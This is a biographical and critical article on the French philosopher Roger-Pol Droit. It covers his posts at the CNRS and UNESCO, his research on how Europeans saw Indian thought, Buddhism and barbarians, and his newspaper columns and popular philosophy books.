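# Roger-Pol Droit: French philosopher, CNRS researcher and newspaper columnist

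## Who is Roger-Pol Droit, and what posts has he held?

Roger-Pol Droit, born in Paris in 1949, is a French philosopher, writer and newspaper columnist. From 1989 until at least 2008 he worked for the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation, studying how European thinkers saw foreign peoples and their thought. Throughout those years he also wrote about philosophy for the daily *Le Monde*, and later for the weekly *Le Point* and the business daily *Les Échos*. His popular books have appeared in about thirty languages.

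Droit began his academic and journalistic careers at the same time. He published his first articles while still a student at the École normale supérieure de Saint-Cloud, a selective state college that trained teachers and researchers, according to *Roger-Pol Droit, parrain de la collection « Le Monde de la philosophie »*, a profile in which *Le Monde* presented him as the patron of a series. Its writer calls him as much an academic as a journalist, though the newspaper was praising its own columnist. Scholars have also taken an interest in his work, and in 2019 the *Revue internationale de philosophie*, an academic journal, devoted an issue to it. In that issue, Thomas (2019) discussed how Droit spreads ideas, in *« Traduire les idées dans le langage de tous »*.

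Droit himself is the main source for the dates of his career. His website has a CV, *Roger-Pol Droit en détail…* (2016), with no entry later than 2008, and separate pages on his research, his teaching and his work for UNESCO. They don't always agree, and they contain errors. For example, *CNRS*, the page on his research, dates his book *Généalogie des barbares* to 1997 in one paragraph and to October 2007, the correct year, in another. Publishers, library catalogues and event programmes confirm several of the posts, but rarely their start or end dates.

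### Louis-le-Grand, Saint-Cloud and the agrégation

After secondary school at the Lycée Jacques-Decour in Paris, Droit attended the Lycée Louis-le-Grand from 1966 to 1969. A lycée is an upper secondary school, but some also run *classes préparatoires*, post-school courses that prepare students for the entrance competitions of France's selective colleges. Louis-le-Grand is among the best known of these lycées. Droit then studied at Saint-Cloud until 1973.

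Droit passed the agrégation in philosophy in 1972, ranking 13th. This is the French state's competitive examination for recruiting teachers, in which candidates are ranked for a fixed number of posts. It was the ordinary way into a career for young philosophers of his generation. His CV is the only source for the rank. Speakers Academy's *Roger-Pol Droit*, a booking agency's biography, also gives the year, but agencies usually get such details from the speaker, so it adds little confirmation.

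### Teaching in schools, and a seminar on the Buddha

For the years between Saint-Cloud and his first school, the CV lists only his column in *Le Monde*, which he dates from 1972. The *Le Monde* profile mentions that he once ran a small company but does not give the dates.

Droit began teaching in schools in 1977 or 1978. *Enseignements*, his page on teaching, lists the lycée at Berck-sur-Mer, on the Channel coast, from 1977 to 1979, and the lycées of Honfleur and Deauville in Normandy from 1980 to 1989. In *Roger-Pol Droit en détail…*, he groups Berck and Honfleur under 1978 to 1989 and omits Deauville. The better guess is 1977, because the teaching page dates the Berck and Normandy years separately, but the start date remains uncertain because only his own account covers these years.

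From 1986 to 1989, Droit was also a programme director at the Collège international de philosophie, then a young institution in Paris. He kept teaching his lycée classes, as the post allowed. According to a presentation on the research website Fabula, the research minister Jean-Pierre Chevènement had asked four philosophers, François Châtelet, Jacques Derrida, Jean-Pierre Faye and Dominique Lecourt, to devise a place for the kind of questioning that the universities were ignoring. They designed the Collège to test philosophy against other disciplines. It awards no degrees, and anyone may attend its seminars. Programme directors make up its governing assembly, and the Collège counted 52 of them in its 2021–22 programme, 15 of them abroad.

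His first seminar there was titled "Le Bouddha philosophe ?" ("The Buddha, a philosopher?"). It dealt with part of the Pali canon, the oldest complete collection of Buddhist scriptures, and raised the question of whether a non-Greek doctrine can properly be called "philosophy". Droit writes in *CNRS* that his later research grew out of this question. He dates the seminar from 1985, a year before the directorship, and cites an account of it in the Collège's journal for July 1986. The account fits that date, so he may have started teaching at the Collège before his formal appointment. A second seminar, on Buddhism and nineteenth-century philosophy, was close to the subject of his thesis.

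### The CNRS, from Poitiers to Villejuif

Droit left the classroom in 1989, the year he published his first book, *L'Oubli de l'Inde*. He went to the CNRS on secondment, which lets a civil servant work for one public service while keeping his place in another. The CNRS employs full-time researchers who have no duty to teach, and for many years Droit gave no regular courses, only occasional seminars abroad, for example at Northwestern University near Chicago.

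The secondment carried the grade of *chargé de recherche* (roughly, research fellow), first class. The CNRS recruited him permanently in 1991 in the second class, one step lower, and he regained the first class in 1994. The research programme he had submitted to the CNRS's selection committee was on the European discovery of Buddhism between 1820 and 1890.

His first unit was the Centre de recherches et de documentation sur Hegel et sur Marx at Poitiers, under Guy Planty-Bonjour and then Jean-Louis Vieillard-Baron. The centre suited him because he thought scholars had generally ignored what Hegel wrote about Buddhism. He finished that programme and began a new one on the Western image of "barbarians". On 1 October 1997 he moved to a unit at Villejuif, just south of Paris, which studied the history of doctrines in late antiquity and the early Middle Ages. Marie-Odile Goulet-Cazé, a specialist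 in ancient philosophy, directed it for most of the time he describes.

At Villejuif he also took part in the unit's collective work in technical philology. He translated and annotated two fragments on the soul by Porphyry, a philosopher of the third century AD, thought to come from a lost treatise. Then he joined a group on the ethics of Chrysippus, an early Stoic whose books survive only in other writers' quotations and reports. Six of the eight passages Droit took on come from Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle. Alexander used Stoic vocabulary even when attacking the Stoics, so a translator has to work out which words report Stoic doctrine and which are Alexander's own. Five of the six passages come from a single treatise that had never been translated. In the summer of 2004 several members of the group each translated a few pages of it, and Droit combined their translations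 to study the argument. He calls the talk he gave on it that year "still very imperfect".

Two publishers confirm Droit's post, describing him as a CNRS researcher in philosophy and a columnist for *Le Monde*. One is the American press that published *The Cult of Nothingness*, the English translation of his book on Buddhism. The other is Penguin Random House, whose author's note in *Roger-Pol Droit* also gives his place and year of birth. The grades, units and transfer dates come from Droit himself.

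### Adviser at UNESCO

Between 1994 and 1999 Droit was also an adviser to Federico Mayor, then Director-General of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. He lists no break in his CNRS employment, so he seems to have held both jobs at once.

Mayor asked him to design and run a programme called "Philosophy and Democracy in the World". It began with a survey of philosophy's place in countries' culture and in the education of their citizens. Droit reports in *UNESCO*, his page on this work, that 87 member states replied with 3,000 pages of answers. International study days followed at the Paris headquarters in February 1995, and a paperback summary came out in September. Over the next four years the programme set up regional networks, launched in Seoul and Santiago in 1996, Sofia in 1997 and Yamoussoukro, in Ivory Coast, in 1999.

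Outside evidence is better for this part of Droit's career than for any other before 2000. A library catalogue lists his *Philosophy and democracy in the world* (1995) as a UNESCO publication. *Déclaration de Paris pour la philosophie* (Boulad-Ayoub and Leroux, 2013) presents a declaration that participants adopted at the study days on 15 and 16 February 1995. Rodríguez Aguilera, of the University of Seville, reviewed the book in *Filosofía y democracia*. He welcomed the idea of promoting philosophy teaching to spread democratic culture, but thought the link between the two was more problematic than it looked and that far more remained to be done than Droit's first comments on the survey results implied. None of this evidence covers what became of the four networks that, according to Droit, were carrying out the programme's practical proposals.

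The rest of the job was largely editorial. In December 1996 he organised a meeting on UNESCO's philosophical future, with the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Paul Ricœur among the speakers. For the occasion he republished lectures that Jean-Paul Sartre, A. J. Ayer, André Malraux and others had given at the Sorbonne during UNESCO's first General Conference in 1946. He then edited two collective volumes. For the one on human rights (1998), contributors including Yasser Arafat, Shimon Peres and Doris Lessing each had to propose a practical way to apply those rights in everyday situations.

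UNESCO continued to hire him for individual projects after 1999. He led a study of its constitution in 2000 and 2001, and spent the first half of 2005 writing a history of the organisation's ideas for its sixtieth anniversary.

### A doctorate at 48 or 49, and what to call it

Droit defended his doctorate on 18 May 1998 at the University of Paris IV, the Sorbonne, nine years into his time at the CNRS. He worked under Michel Hulin, a specialist in Indian philosophy, and his subject was the discovery of Buddhism and European philosophy. He submitted *L'Oubli de l'Inde*, *Le Culte du néant* (1997) and eight articles in place of a new thesis. A jury of six examined them together and unanimously gave him the highest distinction.

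Some of his biographies, including *Roger-Pol Droit en dix lignes* on his own site, call him "docteur d'État", which is puzzling given the date. The *doctorat d'État* was the highest of several French doctorates. It required a very long thesis and entitled its holder to supervise research. A 1984 reform replaced these doctorates with a single shorter one, commonly known as the "new regime" doctorate, and made the right to supervise a separate qualification, the habilitation. Candidates who had already registered could finish under the old rules for a limited time.

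Droit describes his degree most fully in *CNRS*, as a "doctorat d'État nouveau régime sur travaux", which combines the names of the old and new doctorates ("sur travaux" means on the basis of published work). In his CV he writes only "doctorate in philosophy". He most probably holds the post-1984 degree, and "docteur d'État" is a loose title for it, perhaps because two books and eight articles are closer in length to the old thesis than to the new one. The habilitation he defended on 2 April 2008 also suggests that he holds the newer degree, since a holder of the old doctorate would not have needed one.

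That second examination took place at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences. The historian François Hartog, who has written on how the Greeks saw other peoples, supervised it, and the jury included the anthropologist Marc Augé and the Hellenist Marcel Detienne. The title, in English, was "Representations, Otherness, Identity: European Discourses and the Philosophies of Others", and most of the material came from his work on barbarians. The dates of both defences come from his website. A CV circulated with his November 2008 talk, Club Philo's *Spinoza. De quoi est-il le modèle ?* (2008), lists both qualifications and their institutions but not the dates, and labels the doctorate "d'État".

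### Sciences Po, and after

Droit returned to regular teaching in February 2005, when he began a seminar at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies. It ran for 28 hours each spring, in 14 sessions, with 20 to 25 second- and third-year students of many nationalities. Greek or Latin was desirable but not required.

From 2005 to 2007 the seminar's question was "What is a barbarian?". The students read ancient authors beside Montaigne, Nietzsche and Freud, and guests at some sessions included Hartog, the classicist Jacqueline de Romilly and the sinologist François Jullien. Droit says the seminar pushed him to connect his ancient material to present-day questions, and *Généalogie des barbares* came out in the autumn after its third year. In 2008 and 2009 he changed the question to "What is a sage?". In *Sciences Po*, he describes the aim as finding which traits of the wise man stay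 fixed and which vary, by comparing Greek, Roman, Christian and atheist sages with Jewish, Arab, Indian, Chinese and African ones. He wanted to pay particular attention to the sage's relation to politics, which he thought scholars had neglected. *Les Héros de la sagesse* followed in 2009.

The dates he left these posts are less clear. The Club Philo CV lists him at both the CNRS and Sciences Po in November 2008, and on the national ethics committee for the life sciences, which he had joined the year before. *Roger-Pol Droit* (2019), a profile he posted on his site that October, puts all three in the past tense. He therefore left the CNRS between those dates, and Sciences Po between the 2009 seminar and the profile. The usual age limit for French civil servants born in 1949 was 65, which Droit reached in 2014, so he had probably retired from the CNRS by about then.

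He has continued to write. The 2019 profile still lists him as publishing in *Le Monde*, *Les Échos* and *Le Point*, and Speakers Academy offers him as a speaker in English and French. There is no record of him holding an academic post in 2026. His latest dated appearance is in the December 2025 issue of the magazine *Psychologies*. Hélène Fresnel's interview, *Roger-Pol Droit* (2025), marked the release of *L'Entrée en Ehpad*, about moving into a care home for the elderly.

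## What did his research find about Europe's view of India, Buddhism and barbarians?

Droit presented his research in *L'Oubli de l'Inde* (1989), *Le Culte du néant* (1997) and *Généalogie des barbares* (2007). He was particularly interested in whether European thinkers regarded foreigners as philosophers. In all three books he argues that these thinkers' ideas about other peoples came more from Europe's hopes and fears than from new knowledge.

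As a student, Droit believed his teachers when they told him that India and China had no philosophy. At about thirty, he started reading about Zen and Indian Buddhism and found that Sanskrit authors had written at length on questions he was working on, such as whether the self exists. He then wanted to know why his teachers had told him otherwise. In *Un Grec de l'Antiquité n'était pas étonné qu'il y ait des philosophies*, an interview from about 2008, he calls this looking for "the genealogy of this error".

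Genealogy, as Nietzsche and Michel Foucault practised it, is a history of how an idea formed and what purposes it served. Thomas points out that Droit explicitly follows Foucault in this approach. A genealogy of Europe's view of Buddhism has to show that Europeans misread it and then explain why so many able people made the same mistake.

### L'Oubli de l'Inde

*L'Oubli de l'Inde* ("The Forgetting of India") is a polemical essay, with a notice at the front that it is not for specialists. Droit wants to explain why European philosophers from the Schlegel brothers to Nietzsche thought India had philosophy, while Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and their successors thought it had none. Droit (2004) argues that philosophers had forgotten both the mass of Indian texts that specialists had made available and the fact that their own recent predecessors had discussed Indian thought. He doesn't accept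 that the material is too large or too technical, since philosophers keep up with mathematics and quantum physics. He offers his own explanations as hypotheses that he might have to abandon.

Droit says that nobody objected to the idea of non-Greek philosophies until about 1820. His main evidence is older histories of philosophy. Georg Horn's 1655 history divided philosophy after the biblical Flood into "barbarian" and Greek. The most widely read history, Jakob Brucker's *Historia critica philosophiae*, began to appear in 1742 and opens with 350 pages on "barbarian philosophy". Brucker used "barbarian" to mean only non-Greek, and he included Egyptians, Persians, Indians, Hebrews and Chinese. Diderot and d'Alembert reused his analyses in their *Encyclopédie*, and Kant thought well of him.

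Droit later extended the claim back to the Greeks. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, reports that some people trace philosophy to the barbarians. In a scene by the satirist Lucian, Philosophy tells Zeus that she visited the Indians before the Greeks, and that the Indians all climbed down from their elephants to listen. Droit concludes that the Greeks never claimed to be philosophy's only inventors. That goes too far, because Diogenes then rejects the view he reports and credits the Greeks. But the passage does show that people in antiquity could argue about where philosophy began.

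Droit's account of the change starts with excessive enthusiasm for India. Europeans learned Sanskrit at the end of the eighteenth century, and some German Romantics came to believe that India had taught the Greeks philosophy. In 1808 Friedrich Schlegel even proposed that ancient Indians had settled on the Vistula, the Weser and the Oder, and so founded German thought. Hegel presented Greece as the homeland of thought and the only source of philosophy, which Droit reads largely as a defence against the fashion for India. Droit's main hypothesis, though, is that the discovery of Buddhism turned India, in philosophers' imagination, from a source of ancient wisdom into a destructive threat.

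In Droit's account, the first serious resistance to treating Indian thought as philosophy came in 1820, but the real reversal came only in the twentieth century. Schopenhauer defended Asian thought, and Nietzsche still used the expression "Indian philosophy". Husserl later denied that purely theoretical inquiry existed outside Europe, and Heidegger called "Indian philosophy" a contradiction in terms.

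Others date the doubts about Indian philosophy earlier. India lost its place in "philosophy proper" towards the end of the eighteenth century, according to the presentation of *Qu'est-ce que la philosophie indienne ?*, by Eltschinger and Ratié. Thomas (2026) writes that people still hesitated to speak of "Indian philosophy" in the first decades of the nineteenth century. Brucker's history supports Droit's view that scholars had long included India, but "nobody" is probably an exaggeration.

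Gilles Campagnolo, a CNRS philosopher who knows Japanese, objected more sharply to the book's treatment of Hegel in a 2005 review in the journal *Cités*. He warmly recommended the book, but said its charges against Hegel had put him off when he first read it and that he still thought them unjust. He also reported that Droit had largely taken them back in a new preface. Droit still repeated his explanation of Hegel's view of Greece in the interview of about 2008.

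Campagnolo agreed with the complaint about teaching and found that French philosophy courses still ignored the East. In *Trois questions à Roger-Pol Droit*, Droit said he saw little improvement in fifteen years, except that it had become harder to write flatly that there is no Indian philosophy.

### The case that philosophy is Greek

Droit was attacking Heidegger and his followers, who argued that philosophy in the strict sense is the inquiry into Being and non-Being, and that only the Greek language made that inquiry possible. Jean Beaufret, Heidegger's leading French interpreter, compared Plato's *Sophist* with a fable by the Daoist writer Zhuangzi. He found reasoning about Being in Plato but only interesting remarks about life in Zhuangzi.

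Droit replies that the comparison is unfair because it sets a treatise against a fable. India has treatises too, and Sanskrit had the words their authors needed, including *sat* ("being"), *asti* ("is", the same Indo-European word as the Greek *esti*) and *nasti* ("is not").

He also denies that Asian thinkers accept contradictions. He counts 146 uses of the principle of non-contradiction in the main work of Nagarjuna, an early Buddhist philosopher. Aristotle used the same principle to reject contradictory statements and so increase knowledge, while Nagarjuna used it to show that every thesis people try to defend is contradictory, so that they would give up trying to know.

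This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Indians did not reason about being. It is weaker against Heidegger, who could reply that having a verb "to be" is not the same as asking what Being is. The dispute then depends on how "philosophy" is defined, as Droit partly concedes. People can keep the word for the Greek way of thinking or apply it wherever thinkers accept some theses and reject others by argument. Droit prefers the wider definition, which includes Sanskrit treatises and parts of the Talmud and of Quranic commentary. Its advantage is that readers can check a text against it without first deciding where philosophy began.

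Droit also tried to settle the matter by making the texts available. He directed a two-volume anthology, due in March 2009, of translations from Sanskrit, Tibetan, Chinese, Persian, Arabic and Hebrew. Later, in *Dans l'effervescence des philosophies indiennes*, he praised Eltschinger and Ratié for presenting Indian philosophy through its disputes rather than as the usual catalogue of doctrines.

### Le Culte du néant

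The discovery of Buddhism was only a hypothesis in the first book, and Droit spent the next eight years testing it. *Le Culte du néant* ("The Cult of Nothingness") covers philosophers who wrote about Buddhism from roughly 1820 to 1890, from Hegel to Nietzsche in Germany and from Victor Cousin to Charles Renouvier in France. Its bibliography lists nearly 1,500 European works on Buddhism. Droit wanted to know how the belief that Buddhists worship nothingness arose, spread and declined.

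Before 1820 most Europeans had only a vague idea of the Buddha. In a 2004 review of Droit for *Philosophy East and West*, A. J. Nicholson recounts how writers identified the Buddha with the Norse god Woden, or with Mercury because the planet's Sanskrit name is *budha*. Around 1820 scholars began to distinguish Buddhism clearly from Brahmanism, the older religion of the Indian priesthood. They then had to explain its goal, nirvana, which Buddhists describe as the end of craving and suffering.

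Hegel's reading of nirvana was the most influential. Two British scholars, Francis Buchanan and Henry Thomas Colebrooke, had already denied that nirvana meant annihilation. Hegel knew the recent scholarship, but he relied on older books whose ideas came from Jesuit missionaries. In 1827 he told his students that Buddhists believe man "must make himself nothing" and that holiness consists in uniting with God, and so with nothingness.

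This fitted Hegel's own logic, in which pure being has no qualities and is therefore indistinguishable from nothing. A Buddhist who unites with nothingness therefore unites with an absolute that has no qualities. Droit compares this to the view of the Christian mystic Meister Eckhart that we can say only what God is not. On this reading, Hegel was not accusing Buddhists of atheism. Droit judges him more mildly here than in *L'Oubli de l'Inde*.

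Over the next few decades, writers kept the word "nothingness" but lost this logical meaning, and came to see Buddhism as a moral danger. In 1844 Eugène Burnouf, the leading French Sanskrit scholar, published the first rigorous study of the Buddha's teaching and, with some caveats, identified nirvana with total annihilation. Cousin, who shaped the teaching of philosophy in France, admired Sanskrit texts but saw Buddhism as a threat to order. His disciple Jules Barthélemy Saint-Hilaire said it led to "moral suicide", and wondered whether human nature in India was the same as in Europe.

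Schopenhauer was more careful, and wrote that nirvana is nothing only "for us", because we can't describe it from our position. But he also claimed Buddhists as allies in his own pessimism. In *Schopenhauer fils de l'Inde*, Droit calls this a takeover bid. He argues that Schopenhauer wanted to cure people of life itself, while the Buddha's aim was to end the suffering in it.

Droit thinks these writers were revealing their own fears. Loy (2003) quotes his conclusion: "Thinking they were talking about the Buddha, Westerners were talking about themselves." Droit observes that philosophers with very different systems all turned to nothingness when they wrote about Buddhism, so no single system can explain the pattern. Lack of information can't fully explain it either, since Colebrooke's denial was in print. Almost nobody expected Buddhists to convert Europe, and the dangers these writers described,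 such as atheism, disorder and the levelling of social ranks, were ones that Europeans already faced at home. Arthur de Gobineau, for example, described Buddhism as an attempt by an inferior people to overthrow the Aryan Brahmins.

In *CNRS*, he describes the debate as an unnoticed laboratory in which Europeans worked out what nihilism meant, but he does not claim that Buddhism caused European nihilism. The fear faded from about 1864, as scholars began to emphasise Buddhist ethics.

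Part of the agreement has a simpler explanation, which is that Cousin and Barthélemy Saint-Hilaire were following Burnouf, the best authority they had. But his authority doesn't explain their horror, and Droit's case is strongest on that point. Loy, a scholar of Buddhism, found the case persuasive but thought more on Darwin and the loss of religious faith could have strengthened it. He also applied the argument to Westerners today, who treat Buddhism as a practical therapy, a view that suits their own outlook just as well.

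Droit goes further and reads these texts as anticipating the wars and massacres of the twentieth century. A reviewer for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* accepted his idea of a laboratory but not this further claim. The objection is fair, because only someone who knows what happened next can see the resemblance.

### Urs App's earlier date

A more serious challenge concerns the dates. In *The Cult of Emptiness*, App (2012) dates the start of Europe's encounter with Buddhist thought to mid-sixteenth-century Japan, where missionaries were already particularly interested in "nothingness" and "emptiness". He had presented much of the evidence in *The Birth of Orientalism* (2010), where he criticizes several modern writers, including Droit, for crediting nineteenth-century scholars with inventing Buddhism.

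The chapter *Voltaire's Veda* in that earlier book describes a Jesuit report of 1556 on the religions of Japan. The report listed eight Buddhist sects and described Zen meditation as leading to the realisation that "all is nothing". In 1586 the Jesuit Alessandro Valignano published a catechism with a detailed critique of Buddhist doctrine, and a widely used textbook reprinted it in 1593. A Japanese–Portuguese dictionary of 1603 had a special label for Buddhist terms. Europeans had therefore recognised Buddhism as a religion and associated it with nothingness more than two centuries before Hegel's lectures.

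App's evidence shows that Europeans already associated Buddhism with nothingness in the sixteenth century, so a nineteenth-century crisis can't have produced that association. The older material doesn't overturn Droit's account of Hegel, because Droit knew that Hegel's idea came from the missionaries, and his bibliography starts in 1638. His argument still holds in a narrower form, which is that nineteenth-century philosophers inherited the association, and the fears of their own time help to explain why they kept it when better scholarship was available and why it frightened them so much.

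### Généalogie des barbares

In 2005, in the journal *Le Débat*, Michel Hulin, Charles Malamoud and Bernard Faure discussed and criticised the first two books. Droit called his reply "Philosopher and barbarian, is it possible?", a question he had by then followed from India to the ancient world. He had first planned a history of the phrase "barbarian philosophy". As he read, he noticed that the Greeks had no equivalent of the modern idea of barbarism as cruelty, and from 2001 he studied the origins of that idea. *Généalogie des barbares*, the main work behind his 2008 habilitation, traces the word "barbarian" from Homer to the present.

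Droit found that the word "barbarian" has no fixed meaning. At different times it has meant people who preserve old traditions and people who destroy learning, and both Christians and non-Christians. He therefore studied how people use the word, and calls it an "operator of division" because speakers use it to separate insiders from outsiders. Speakers who value correct speech apply it to someone who speaks badly, while those who value civic freedom apply it to a tyrant's subject. For those who value virtue, a dishonest Greek can be a barbarian too.

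For the Greeks, the division between themselves and barbarians began with language. Homer calls the Carians, allies of Troy, "barbarophone" because of their harsh speech. *Logos* means both speech and reason, so Greeks could suspect that people who spoke oddly also reasoned badly and were unfit to govern themselves by law. But "barbarian" could also be neutral or even admiring. Plato respected the Egyptians' learning, and some later Greeks thought barbarian sages superior to their own.

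According to *Généalogie des barbares* (Droit, 2007), the Romans supplied the first part of the modern idea of the barbarian. Cicero and others contrasted *humanitas*, the natural solidarity of human beings, with *feritas*, a savagery that can break out in any society or person. Christians then made compassion and weakness into virtues, which made violence their opposite. The Gothic, Vandal and Hun invasions completed the association between barbarians and inhumanity. In antiquity a person was a barbarian by birth, whereas in the modern sense people become barbarians by what they do. French law still uses the term "acts of barbarism".

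This is why Droit describes the book as the sketch of a history of inhumanity, meaning a history of the idea rather than of atrocities. He traces how people gradually came to see inhumanity as a capacity inside every society and person, and not as a trait of distant peoples. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries Europeans looked for barbarians at home, among workers, rebels and Jews, and Freud finally located a destructive force in the mind itself.

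Droit also sees a recurring pattern in which people proclaim that all humans are equal, the category of barbarian disappears, and a new barbarism follows. His examples are St Paul and the later Inquisition, and the Revolution of 1789 and the Terror. He says it would be stupid and dangerous to conclude that equality causes barbarism. Even without a causal claim, the pattern is the weakest part of his argument, because the gap between the proclamation and the barbarism is more than a thousand years in the first example and only four in the second.

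The philosopher Robert Redeker reviewed Droit favourably in the newspaper *Tageblatt*. He noted that the book reverses the Greek view that barbarians had too little reason, since Droit's modern barbarian resembles a philosopher whose reason is out of control. Droit's example for the future is what he calls the "murder of chance". He feared that genetic screening, cloning and surveillance could remove unpredictability from human life, and with it human freedom.

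## How has he written philosophy for newspapers and general readers?

Droit says his column in *Le Monde* began in 1972, at least five years before he first taught in a school and 17 years before he joined the CNRS. He later wrote popular books on philosophy, and critics have disagreed about whether the best known of them is philosophy.

### The columns

In *Roger-Pol Droit en détail…*, Droit says he began working for *Le Point* in 2003 and for *Les Échos* in 2008. He later wrote columns on technology, among other subjects.

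Droit introduces readers to new books and research in "Figures libres", his column in *Le Monde des livres*, the weekly book supplement of *Le Monde*. The title is the French term for the freestyle part of a sports competition. According to *Roger-Pol Droit, parrain de la collection « Le Monde de la philosophie »*, he also writes interviews and longer features, and his work for the paper runs to thousands of pages. Thomas compares the columns to a painter's sketches, because Droit looks for a book's central argument and conveys its general shape without summarising it.

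Droit's piece on the utopian socialist Charles Fourier in *Le Monde* of 29 January 1999, on the page headed "la chronique de Roger-Pol Droit", is a good example of how he writes for general readers. It covers two studies by the Fourier scholar Simone Debout and two editions of Fourier's own writings, more than 1,600 pages in total. Droit begins with a two-page letter from 1827 in which Fourier broke up and respelled his words so that they make sense only when read aloud. The column's title, "Jean suisse hure", also looks like nonsense but sounds like *j'en suis sûr*, "I'm sure of it".

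Nineteenth-century cataloguers filed the letter as a joke, but Debout considers it the best introduction to Fourier, and Droit explains why. Droit argues that a single idea lies behind both the criticism of commerce by Fourier, whom Marx compared to Hegel, and his plans for orgies and for learned councils on the merits of small pies. Most utopians want to create order by reducing the differences between people, whereas Fourier thought that a society would hold together better if it combined more of those differences, and he treated words in the same spirit.

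Droit admits that he can't fit so many pages into a few lines, and he doesn't compare Debout's reading with anyone else's. The column is therefore weak as criticism. But a reader who had never heard of Fourier would learn one clear idea about him and have a reason to read the books.

That winter he also wrote columns on Spinoza, announced on the front page of *Le Monde*'s supplement on 26 February, and on how the West saw the Orient, a subject close to his own research, announced in *Le Monde* on 26 March. He has written obituaries too. In *Mort de la philosophe Monique Castillo*, he praised Castillo, a Kant specialist who died in September 2019, for being neither a media icon nor a recluse. He feared that thinkers like her, trained in theory but curious about the present, were dying out.

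It is unclear which of his columns continue in 2026. "Figures libres" was still weekly when *Le Monde* published its profile of him, which mentions a 2020 paperback and so dates from that year or later. *Roger-Pol Droit en dix lignes* calls him a columnist at both *Le Point* and *Les Échos*, but it is undated, so the evidence for those two columns is weaker.

### Foucault and the Le Mans forum

Droit interviewed Michel Foucault in June 1975, a few weeks after Foucault published *Discipline and Punish*, his history of the prison. Droit was in his mid-twenties, and he later adopted Foucault's historical method in his research. Foucault rarely talked about himself, but in the interviews he discussed his aims and his relation to his writing. According to the publisher Odile Jacob, Droit later collected three of the interviews, all already published in the press, and added his memories of Foucault.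 The book came out in 2004, twenty years after Foucault's death.

Droit explained his approach to interviewing in *La Compagnie des contemporains* (2002), which includes his interviews with Pierre Bourdieu, Jürgen Habermas and Claude Lévi-Strauss. He tries to understand another person's thinking from within and reproduce its logic, and he hides any disagreement or irritation. He doesn't claim this is neutral, since choosing whom to interview favours some debates over others. Readers get a faithful account of what a thinker believes, but they have to find the objections themselves.

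Droit used public debates to put opposing views side by side. In 1989 he helped to start the Forum Le Monde-Le Mans, an annual series of debates that linked the newspaper with the city of Le Mans and its university. He ran it until 1995, with 175 speakers in total, about 25 a year, and presented the seven volumes that came out of it. His CV calls him the forum's creator, but the programme for Forum Le Monde Le Mans (2003) names Henry Lelièvre as his co-founder.

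Each year the forum took up a question that a non-specialist could understand. According to the list kept by Forum Le Monde Le Mans, the first was what science and philosophy are for, and later ones included whether antiquity is modern, how to think about money, whether art is a form of knowledge, where happiness lies and whether the future depends on us. The last question under Droit was how far people should tolerate one another, a subject he returned to in *La Tolérance expliquée à tout le monde*. The forum continued without him and held its thirtieth edition in 2018, under the title "Tous philosophes ?" ("All philosophers?").

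### Introductions to philosophy

The *Le Monde* profile, which dates from 2020 or later, credits Droit with more than fifty volumes, including his research and interviews, and with translations into some thirty languages. Odile Jacob, only one of his publishers, lists 17 titles. *On a trop longtemps vécu sur une vision reduite de la philosophie*, an interview probably from about 2010, says his best-known book, *101 expériences de philosophie quotidienne*, had been translated into 22 languages. The later profile gives 24, most likely because two more translations had appeared.

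*La Philosophie expliquée à ma fille* ("Philosophy Explained to My Daughter", 2004) is the simplest of his introductions, and *La Compagnie des philosophes* (1998), a set of portraits from Socrates to Gilles Deleuze, is among the most demanding. *Une brève histoire de la philosophie* (2008) won a book prize from the teaching staff of Sciences Po, where Droit was then teaching. In it he compares philosophy to sport, which people can take up as professionals or as occasional amateurs.

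*Maîtres à penser* (2011) shows how he makes a difficult subject approachable. Its twenty chapters on twentieth-century philosophers have titles in the manner of eighteenth-century novels. *La philophilie de Roger-Pol Droit*, a favourable review, quotes several of them. In one, Henri Bergson "has to wait, like everyone else, for the sugar to melt". This refers to Bergson's own argument, in which he used the wait for sugar to dissolve in water to distinguish time as people live it from time as physicists measure it. In another, William James gets rid of metaphysics with the help of a squirrel. James had described a man circling a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends only on what "go round" means, and James thought many metaphysical disputes were like this.

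A reviewer in *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, a newspaper for doctors, also liked the way Droit starts from an experience and then shows how a philosopher analysed it. The method suits thinkers who argued from examples, such as Bergson and James, but probably works less well for those whose arguments depend on a long chain of definitions.

### The 101 experiments

*101 expériences* (Droit, 2001), listed on the publisher's English page as *101 Experiences of Daily Philosophy*, consists of exercises, with hardly any doctrine. Readers might peel an apple in their head, walk in the dark or telephone someone at random. The instructions imitate the practical columns of women's magazines. A reader on LibraryThing's page for *101 Experiments in the Philosophy of Everyday Life* notes that Droit states how long each experiment takes, what equipment it needs and what effect to expect.

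In the second experiment, the reader empties a word of its meaning by picking up an ordinary object and repeating its name, perhaps twenty times, until the name gradually becomes only a noise. The object is still there, but for a moment it seems to have no name. Droit wants readers to feel how fragile the link between words and things is. In *Esprit d'enfance* (2017) he developed this idea, arguing that people can never put the world completely into words, and that their words mean more than they realise because each word has a history older than its speakers.

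Psychologists call this effect semantic satiation, and it is easy to reproduce. A reviewer for the Australian magazine *Eureka Street* remembered trying it with a sister, using the word "door", and being surprised at how soon it sounded arbitrary. But the experiment can't prove Droit's view of language. The meaning soon comes back, so a sceptic could reply that repetition tires the listener and reveals nothing about words. The experiment is better understood as a way to make someone curious about the question.

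Droit seems to have intended no more than that. In *Entretien avec Henri Gougaud*, an interview with a writer and storyteller, he compares the book to collections of amusing physics experiments to do at home with bits of string. He wanted small household tasks to give a glimpse of basic metaphysical questions. He also says the experiments are not philosophy in the institutional sense, and that he kept them separate from his CNRS work.

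Droit claims the Cynics of ancient Greece and Ludwig Wittgenstein as philosophical ancestors of his experiments. The Cynics taught through actions, and Crates had would-be disciples drag a dried fish through the streets on a string to get used to ridicule. Wittgenstein saw philosophy as a cure for "mental cramps" that come from misusing language. Several experiments are also meant to weaken the reader's sense of a fixed self, because Droit is drawn to the idea, close to Buddhism, that "I" is more an effect of language than a reality. In this respect the book is closer to his research than he suggests when he separates the two.

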